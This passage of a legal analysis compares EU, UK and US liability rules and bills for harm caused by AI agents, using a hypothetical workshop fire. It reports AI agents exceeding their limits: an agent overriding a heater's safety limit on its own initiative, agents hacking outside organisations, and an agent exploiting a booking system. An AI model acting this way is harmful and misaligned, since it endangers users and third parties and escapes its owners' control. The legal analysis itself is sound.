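Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person "is not reduced or disallowed" if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. But if the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce the award or refuse it entirely.

In the neighbour's claim, the man is the third party. Suppose a court hearing version C finds the agent defective and the man half to blame. The neighbour can still collect his full $100,000 from either company, even if the man is insolvent. In an American state with several liability, the neighbour would get only $50,000 if the man were insolvent. The company that pays may be able to recover part of the money from the man under national law, but the companies bear the risk that he can't pay.

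The man's own claim is different because he is the injured person. If the court reduces his award by half, he receives $20,000. Unlike the law in many American states, the article sets no percentage of fault at which he loses everything. It also gives no formula for the reduction. A court could refuse the whole claim if he had read the warning carefully and gone to bed, or reduce it only slightly if he had clicked without thinking. In version B, where he asked only for a warm room, he should recover everything unless the company proves he knew what the agent might do.

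The fault of "any person for whom the injured person is responsible" also counts, so if the man's employee had confirmed the override, the company could probably use that mistake against the man's claim.

The neighbour is protected even if a crime contributed to the damage. Under the recitals, the manufacturer should still pay in full when, for example, a hacker exploits a security flaw. If the man had deliberately used the agent to burn down the house next door, he would still be a third party in the neighbour's claim, so his crime would not reduce the neighbour's compensation. But the neighbour would first have to prove a defect, and it is less obvious that people can expect a heating agent to resist its owner's attempt to commit arson. The companies' arguments about the user therefore matter mostly when the court decides whether the product was defective. Once it has found a defect, they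 matter only to the user's own claim.

A company cannot use its terms to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive. OpenAI's term about using ChatGPT at one's "sole risk" would not defeat such a claim. The directive also does not list consent as a defence, so a manufacturer would have to argue that the user was at fault for deciding to take the risk.

### Proving a defect from outside

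The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A neighbour cannot see the deployer's settings or the model's test results, so the directive helps him in two ways.

A claimant can ask the court to order a company to disclose evidence once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but the judge can require the company to present the material in a form people can understand. The company can obtain evidence from the claimant in the same way, including his copy of his conversation with the AI agent.

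The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

- The product is defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- The defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
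- Either point, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point is likely.

In version B, the neighbour would argue that the override was an obvious malfunction, because the man asked for heat and the agent disabled a safety limit to provide it. That argument is weaker in version A, where the agent did what the man told it to. The neighbour would first request the interaction log. But a company has to disclose only evidence it has, so one that never kept a log may avoid the presumption for withholding evidence. The neighbour would then need the presumption about excessive difficulty. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan to make that presumption easier to use, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

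The company can still avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably use this defence often, since they cannot fully predict how their models behave. The company must prove this for the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so the defence would not help a deployer that learned of an override in one home and failed to update the agents in others. Finland will not allow the defence, while Germany will keep it for most products.

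### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law to cover claims that product liability leaves out. According to its *Questions and answers* (2022), the law would apply to fault-based claims by any victim against providers, developers or users of AI, for any damage that national law covers. PocketOS could therefore have used it if national law allowed compensation for its loss.

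The proposal would still have required claimants to prove fault, such as a breach of a safety duty, and would not have made anyone strictly liable. The court would then have presumed that the fault led to what the AI did, if that was reasonably likely. Judges could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if a company refused.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was more lenient towards private users. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. In version A, the neighbour could have argued that ordering the override was material interference. In version B, he would have had to prove the link between the man's fault and the agent's act without the presumption.

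In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying. But Parliament's consumer protection committee also opposed the proposal, calling it premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew it that October.

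The argument returned after AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026. In a debate on 22 October, a commissioner blamed national governments for the failure (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while centre-right members say that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, is enough. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, replies that its fines punish companies without compensating victims.

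Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The revised Product Liability Directive handles that situation best. The break-ins are a better argument for a new law, because the victims were organisations and some of the models were still in testing. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service.

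Each country therefore still sets its own rules for fault claims over AI, so the man's liability to his neighbour could depend on where they live. Germany's highest civil court held in 2018 that homeowners had to compensate a neighbour after a roofer they had hired started a fire, even though the homeowners had not been careless. A court could easily extend that reasoning to an AI agent the owner had put to work. In France, the keeper of a thing is generally liable without fault for the damage it causes, but a special rule for fires that spread from someone's property requires the neighbour to prove fault.

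### Google's search summaries

A Munich court has considered the related question of whether a company can defend an AI system's mistake by saying that users should have checked it. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary search results, falsely connected two Munich publishers with subscription traps and other dubious practices, apparently by confusing them with disreputable businesses.

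The publishers asked the Munich Regional Court I to stop Google from repeating the claims. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect liability for this kind of interference with someone's rights. Courts had applied the indirect form to conventional search engines, which point to other people's statements and usually have to act only after someone notifies them of a clear violation.

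In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, which became widely known in June, the court held Google directly liable. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the summaries were worded differently from their sources, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would have left the victims without a remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order.

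Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that each summary was a complete statement in itself and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). It also thought the summaries would be pointless if users had to check every one (Semafor, *German court rules on Google AI liability*).

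The result seems right because the publishers were third parties: readers can protect themselves from a false belief by checking the links, but the publishers cannot make them check. The case for blaming the user is stronger when the user relies on an answer and personally suffers the loss, and stronger still when the user is a professional, like the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.

The ruling is a limited guide to liability. It is an interim injunction from a regional court, and Google said it would appeal. The court ordered Google to stop making the statements but did not award damages, which would normally require proof of fault. The users had only typed search queries, whereas someone who tells a chatbot to write a damaging story about a competitor would share responsibility for the result.

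### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. The rest of the United Kingdom still relies on a 1987 statute based on the old directive. For self-driving vehicles, British law does more than EU law to make sure victims get paid quickly.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, which leaves the technical dispute to two companies that can afford it.

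A victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. The person in charge of the vehicle gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to his negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate. An insurer can also refuse to cover the policyholder's own injuries if he made software changes that the policy prohibits, or failed to install an update that he should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured third party, but may be able to recover the money from the policyholder.

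The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly sets up a system for authorising and regulating self-driving vehicles. It also limits the criminal liability of the "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control of an authorised vehicle while it drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence. Instead, a regulator can fine the company that obtained the authorisation or withdraw the authorisation.

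The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive and keeps the duties that don't concern the driving itself, such as insuring the vehicle, keeping it roadworthy and making sure children wear seat belts. The car can issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over within a set time. Once that time runs out, the user is responsible again for how the vehicle is driven, even if they haven't taken over.

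This arrangement avoids much of the unfairness that Tschider describes, in which a company blames a human supervisor for failing to catch a machine's mistake, because the law specifies in advance when the person may stop watching. The arrangement would not have protected McGee, the Tesla driver in *Benavides*, because Autopilot required constant supervision and a British driver using such a system remains fully responsible. The scheme is largely untried. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the 2024 Act in full in the second half of 2027.

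Several parts of it would suit software agents, but each depends on something that agents currently lack.

| Rule for vehicles | Equivalent for a home-control agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays the victim first | An insurer pays the neighbour and then pursues the companies | Compulsory insurance |
| The user is not to blame for how an authorised vehicle drives | The user is not to blame for steps he did not choose | A regulator that authorises agents |
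| The vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver | The agent must be at least as safe as a careful caretaker | An agreed standard for each task |
| A transition demand gives the user time to take over | The agent stops and waits for an answer | A rule on how much warning and time the user needs |

If these rules applied to the workshop fire, the insurer would pay the neighbour $100,000 in all three versions. The man would have a good defence in version B, because the agent never asked him to intervene. In version C he had a clear warning and a chance to refuse, so he would be responsible for his answer. A message sent while he was asleep should not count, since a demand is fair only if the person can respond. Version A resembles a prohibited change to the vehicle's software, and the insurer might recover some of its money from him.

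The 2018 Act excludes property in the insured person's custody, so a similar law for agents would probably not cover the man's $40,000 workshop loss. He would still have to recover the money through his home insurance or a claim against the companies.

The British model would be easiest to copy for agents that control heaters, machinery or other physical equipment. Regulators could test those agents against known hazards, and insurers could set prices from accident records. A general-purpose assistant would be much harder to cover, because no single standard like that of a careful driver fits all the jobs it can do.

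## Bills in Congress and the states

American legislators have proposed several ways to divide the losses that AI systems cause, but few have become law. California barred defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy, but it did not create a new claim. The main bills in Congress and Rhode Island would create new claims, though they differ on who is liable, what the injured person has to prove, how a user's instruction or misuse affects the result, and whether a company can avoid liability by contract.

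### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", both take this view, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September Bessent told Congress that safety is best assured when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

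That seems to invite suits against developers, but the White House has also tried to limit them. In March 2026 it published a policy framework recommending that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). The recommendation would not affect version B of the workshop fire, where the man asked only for a warm room. If he had ordered the agent to burn down his neighbour's house, the recommendation could protect the developer even if the developer's safeguards were poor. Version A, where he ordered the agent to override the heater's limit, is less clear, because a careless order is not necessarily unlawful.

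Stanciuc reports that legal experts doubt existing law covers enough cases. The main federal hacking law requires intent, and Gabriel Weil thinks that in some cases nobody would be liable for what an agent did. That gap matters most when everyone took reasonable care, because otherwise the person harmed can already sue for negligence or under product liability.

On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". This warning may persuade a large developer to pay, but it doesn't give an injured third party a right to compensation.

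Senators debated liability for AI agents at a hearing on 30 September, after AI companies disclosed several break-ins by their models. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired it, said that if a recklessly made AI agent does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Two other Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Donald Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, thought voluntary commitments would not be enough.

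Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to the hearing. The company said it supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not mention liability in its statement.

Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, told the senators that the common law adapts well to new situations, and that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission could hold AI companies to account. But he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would apply it to developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury. Ohm also proposed a right to sue under the hacking law. An organisation whose data an agent had stolen would have to rely on that right instead, but he described it as one for consumers.

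### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), numbered S. 2937, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it with Hawley in September 2025. A developer would be liable if the injured person proved any one of four things and showed that it caused the harm:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless in its instructions or warnings.
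- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last ground is strict liability, which applies even to a developer that took every possible care. In design cases the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The bill puts this requirement under the careless-design ground but words it in terms of strict liability, so courts would have to decide whether it applies to both grounds. If the requirement applies only to careless design, strict liability would be much easier to prove.

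Under the bill, a court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. Developers would not have to warn about obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under eighteen.

Claims under the bill cover financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical damage. The man who had to pay for an unwanted Davos sponsorship could therefore sue to recover his money, which ordinary tort law might not allow. PocketOS, the company that lost its database, probably could not sue, because although the bill provides for liability for harm to a "business or consumer", its section on lawsuits lets only individuals and attorneys general bring them.

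The bill covers users because its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses or operates an AI system for "personal or commercial use". The man heating his workshop would be a deployer. The company that sold him the agent would probably be a developer as well, since it designed the finished system.

A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse causes the harm. A use the developer intended cannot be misuse. If the developer never specified an intended use, the court would infer one from how the developer marketed and distributed the product. A user who is merely careless would not be liable under this rule, but the victim could still sue under state negligence law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

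The bill does not define "intentionally." A user might know that he was departing from the instructions without knowing that this was dangerous. The workshop owner might be in that position if he had read "do not exceed the limit" and assumed the limit was meant to save electricity.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable under this bill to the same extent as the developer, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. Many states have similar rules for shops that sell defective goods, and they make sense for a business that chose its supplier. But under this bill, the neighbour could also argue that the man must pay for a bankrupt developer's defect. A judge would probably resist that result. Congress could prevent it by excluding private users from the definition of deployer, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary repeats the definition without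 such an exception.

The bill would bar companies from using their terms to waive a person's rights or to "unreasonably" limit liability. OpenAI's term that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" would therefore be no defence to a claim under the bill. The restriction would also apply to contracts between developers and deployers, though a court might accept a reasonable cap on liability between two large companies.

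The bill is meant to make liability more predictable, but it leaves a large gap by having no rule on the injured person's own carelessness. In version C, where the man confirmed the override after a fire warning, a court would have to decide whether to reduce his award under state comparative fault rules or some federal equivalent.

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin argued that letting victims sue would force companies to design for safety. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would leave companies free to decide how to make their systems safe. The bill's supporters include child-safety groups and the American Association for Justice, whose members are trial lawyers and would gain work from it.

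The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which takes the defendants' side, objects that the bill's findings attribute teenagers' deaths to chatbots although no court had yet held a company liable. Congress can act before a verdict, but the complaint about the wording is fair because the findings present disputed facts as settled.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included much the same rules in a broader draft, the Trump America AI Act, which she released in March 2026. According to the Office of Senator Blackburn, the draft would make developers liable on the same four grounds, and deployers liable for the same modifications and intentional misuse. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft also imposes a duty of care on both developers and deployers. The law firm thinks the draft may leave considerable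 room for state law, although it aims to create a single federal rulebook.

### Agents that hack

Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower and would amend the federal hacking law. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026. The bill has separate tests for the people who operate agents and the companies that develop them, according to a report from Taiwan, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

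An operator would be liable if he knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

According to Roll Call, Hawley had earlier described the test for companies as "reckless design". Recklessness is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable precautions, because it normally means ignoring a known risk. The difference would matter a great deal to an executive facing prison. Stanciuc also describes the developer's test as a failure to set reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

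Either version of the bill would address a problem the Ninth Circuit left open when it held that Perplexity's shopping agent was a tool of its user. If the Australian gym episode happened in the United States, the man would have a good defence, because he did not know that his agent would exploit the booking system. The developer might still be liable if it had done too little to prevent hacking.

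A test based on knowledge could also reward users for giving vague instructions, although criminal courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

News reports of the bill do not mention liability releases. Releases would matter less here than in a product case, because a private contract cannot stop a prosecution and a stranger who is hacked has usually not signed one. The bill would not apply to the workshop fire, because the man had given the agent access to his own heater.

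### Paying strangers even when the developer was careful

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. It would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft is meant to help third parties sue. It would therefore help the neighbour in version B more than any negligence rule would. Neither Stanciuc nor Wu explains whether a user's reckless order or a contract could change the developer's liability.

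Rhode Island legislators have tried a more detailed version of this idea. In 2025 Senator Victoria Gu introduced S0358, and Representative Lauren Carson introduced a companion bill in the House. The text of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) would make developers of the largest AI models strictly liable for injuries to non-users, if two conditions are met:

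- The model did something that would be negligence, another civil wrong or a crime if a competent adult did it.
- Neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The first condition is met if a person who acted as the agent did would have committed a wrong. For example, disabling a fire limit qualifies if a human caretaker would have been careless to do it. Some wrongs also require a particular state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. A court would presume that the system had that state of mind if a person who acted the same way would have had it. The developer could try to disprove this, but could not argue that software has no mental states.

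Under the second condition, the user's order could end the strict claim altogether. If the man could reasonably have anticipated the override, the neighbour would have only ordinary claims against him and the companies. This works like the old rule of contributory negligence, except that the neighbour loses the strict claim because of someone else's fault rather than his own. Under the EU's new product liability directive, by contrast, a third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

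The sponsors of the Rhode Island bill wanted to fill a gap in the law while keeping existing claims. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), they explain that a malicious or careless user is already liable, but a victim of an AI system's own misbehaviour may be unable to recover from anyone. Weil supported the bill for that reason. However, a careless user may have no money, in which case the victim is no better off under the bill.

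An intermediary could also prevent the neighbour from relying on strict liability. The bill's definition of an intermediary includes any business that "scaffolded" the model, which means building software around it so that it can use tools. The company that connected the agent to the heater did this. If that company should have anticipated the override, the model's developer would not be strictly liable. Neither would the company, because the bill applies only to developers, so the neighbour would have to prove that the company was careless.

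The developer could also avoid liability by proving that the model performed as carefully as the law expects of a human doing the same job. It would have a further defence if the model merely failed to do what the user wanted, in a way that would not be negligent in a person. The bill excludes defamation. It has no clause on releases, but such a clause would add little because the claimants are people who did not use the system.

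The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed the bill, arguing that a product may contain several models and that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses it. That is a good objection to holding the developer liable for a deployer's mistake, but the bill already protects the developer when the deployer should have anticipated the problem. The objection is weaker when an agent does something that nobody downstream had reason to expect. The developer may not have seen the particular heater, but it trained the model and could test how it treats safety limits in general.

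Senators held S0358 for further study in March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from June. Carson tried again in 2026 with H8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new bill covered injured users as well as non-users and dropped the requirement that the model be very large. It also replaced the test of what the user could have anticipated with a test of whether the user's negligence led to the harm.

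One change in H8052 could have left victims worse off than they are now. It made proof that the AI met the human standard of care an "absolute defense", even against claims under the existing common law. For example, a self-driving car might brake as fast as a careful human but lack a cheap sensor that would have let it stop sooner. Under ordinary product liability, an injured pedestrian could sue the manufacturer over the missing sensor, but H8052 might have blocked that claim. The bill also did not stop developers from using their terms of use to exclude the new liability to injured users.

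The Business Coalition repeated its objections, and a House committee held the bill for further study in March. *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI, crypto* (Castro, 2026) lists the House bill on AI injuries among the proposals that failed that year.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* mentions Illinois and New York among the other states considering product liability bills. It also describes state proposals to make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others that would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. Such protection rewards companies for good procedures, but the neighbour could lose his claim because the company followed those procedures, even though they failed to prevent the fire.

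### The Future of Life Institute's two model bills

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures, one on ordinary accidents and one on catastrophes.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat a general-purpose model capable of causing serious harm as a product, and its developer as the manufacturer. The claimant would still have to prove a defect. Among other things, the court would consider whether:

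- a person could realistically have stopped the harm, for instance by approving each action
- the developer's safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them
- the developer had tested the model properly before release

The bill treats confirmation steps more carefully than most proposals do. A control that people cannot realistically use would not clear the developer of liability. If the workshop owner had to approve thirty harmless requests an evening, the companies could not rely simply on having an approval button. Developers would also have to keep records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against one that failed to produce them.

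A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm. Prompting and routine fine-tuning do not count as alterations, so a user's instruction, however reckless, could not give the developer this defence. The instruction could still affect the case, since a court might find that the model was not defective or that the instruction was the real cause of the harm.

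Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause. As in the AI LEAD Act, "deployer" includes people who use a model for themselves, so on a literal reading the neighbour could collect the full $100,000 from the man in version B without proving that he was careless. The man could then try to recover the money from the companies. Making him pay first would be an odd result for a bill whose stated purpose is to stop developers from passing liability down to weaker parties. He could argue that typing a request did not contribute to how anyone deployed the model, but the bill would be better if it expressly exempted private users.

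Terms of use could not waive or limit a claim under the bill. A developer also could not make a deployer or user indemnify it. The ban covers only indemnities in favour of the developer, so the company that sold the heating agent might still try to make the man cover its losses.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends some of the same measures to Congress, including joint and several liability and limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities. It argues that those who are responsible for the harm and best able to prevent it should bear the cost.

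The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable, but only for disasters. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The bill exempts deployers and ordinary users from this liability, though they could still be liable under other laws. Neither a user's malicious order nor the developer's terms of use would excuse the developer.

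The Future of Life Institute, like Weil, compares frontier AI with blasting in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It argues that victims cannot prove a defect when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. This argument about evidence applies equally to a single house fire, which the bill would not cover.

However, many small accidents might together meet a threshold, because property damage is totaled over twelve months, and deaths and injuries from one developer's models can also be added up over a year. At $140,000 each, 7,143 workshop fires would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer of a very popular home agent could then be strictly liable for every fire, while a smaller competitor whose agents were just as dangerous would not be.

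### Drafts about preventing disasters

Some of the most prominent bills of autumn 2026 are mainly about when the government can stop a dangerous model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that includes a duty of care for AI companies. If injured people could rely on that duty in court, it might help the neighbour prove negligence. But the draft would also override state AI laws, which could block bills like Rhode Island's.

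Anthropic presented its own draft bill to lawmakers in October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government act against advanced models only over imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The report does not describe any terms on who would compensate an injured person.

### The workshop fire under three bills

The AI LEAD Act, Rhode Island's 2025 bill and the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill give the neighbour different rights. Suppose that in version A the man has no money, and a jury assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to him and 20 per cent to each company. The model is large enough for all three bills to apply.

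Under the AI LEAD Act, the neighbour would argue that overriding a heater's limit is a foreseeable misuse and that a locked limit would have been a reasonable alternative design. The man would also be liable if he knew the override was contrary to the product's intended use. That would be hard to show if the company had advertised complete control over every setting.

The bill makes each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which can be read in two ways. If each party pays only for its own portion, the neighbour collects $40,000 from the companies. If each party is liable for the whole fire because its conduct helped cause all of it, he collects $100,000 from them. The sponsors should clarify which they mean, because the user will often be unable to pay.

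Rhode Island's bill would give the neighbour no new claim in version A, because the man intended the override. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the neighbour could collect the whole $100,000 from either company if he proved that the model was defective and that that company's conduct was a proximate cause.

In version B the man used the agent as its makers intended, so under the AI LEAD Act he would not be liable for misuse. Rhode Island's bill seems designed for this situation, but the neighbour could still lose the strict liability claim because the company that connected the heater should have expected trouble.

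| Bill | Neighbour's claim in version A | Neighbour's claim in version B | Man's own $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | $40,000 or $100,000 from the companies, depending on how a court reads the bill | $100,000 from the companies if he proves one of the four grounds | He can sue, but the effect of his own fault is unclear |
| Rhode Island S0358 | No new claim | $100,000 from the developer without proof of carelessness, unless the man or the other company could have anticipated the override | Not covered, because he is the user |
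| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | $100,000 from either company if the model was defective | The same, with a possible claim against the man too | He can sue under the state's usual product liability rules, and the terms of use cannot stop him |

### Where the bills stand

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The model bills have no legal effect unless a state adopts them.

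| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard | Effect of the user's instruction or misuse | Can a contract remove liability? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Developers, and sometimes deployers, including private users | Carelessness, broken promise or dangerous defect | Foreseeable misuse does not excuse the developer; intentional misuse makes the user liable too | No, though reasonable limits may survive | Introduced September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee; not passed |
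| Blackburn's draft | Developers and deployers | The same four grounds, plus a duty of care | Intentional misuse can make a deployer liable | Not covered in the summaries | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Operator: knowledge. Developer: no reasonable precautions | An operator who knew of the danger is liable | Not covered in news reports | Announced 1 October 2026; not passed |
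| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liable even with reasonable care | Not covered in news reports | Not covered in news reports | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Rhode Island S0358 | Developers of very large models | Strict, if a human would have been at fault | Ends the strict claim if the user intended or could have anticipated the conduct | No clause, but claimants are non-users | Died June 2025 |
| Rhode Island H8052 | Developers | Strict, with absolute defences | Ends the claim if the user intended the conduct or his negligence led to it | No clause | Failed in the 2026 session |
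| Future of Life Institute: product liability | Developers, distributors and deployers | Defect | A prompt is not an alteration that excuses the developer | No | Model bill, July 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute: catastrophic harm | Developers only | Strict, for disasters | No defence for the developer | No | Model bill, July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | No liability terms reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Presented to lawmakers, October 2026 |
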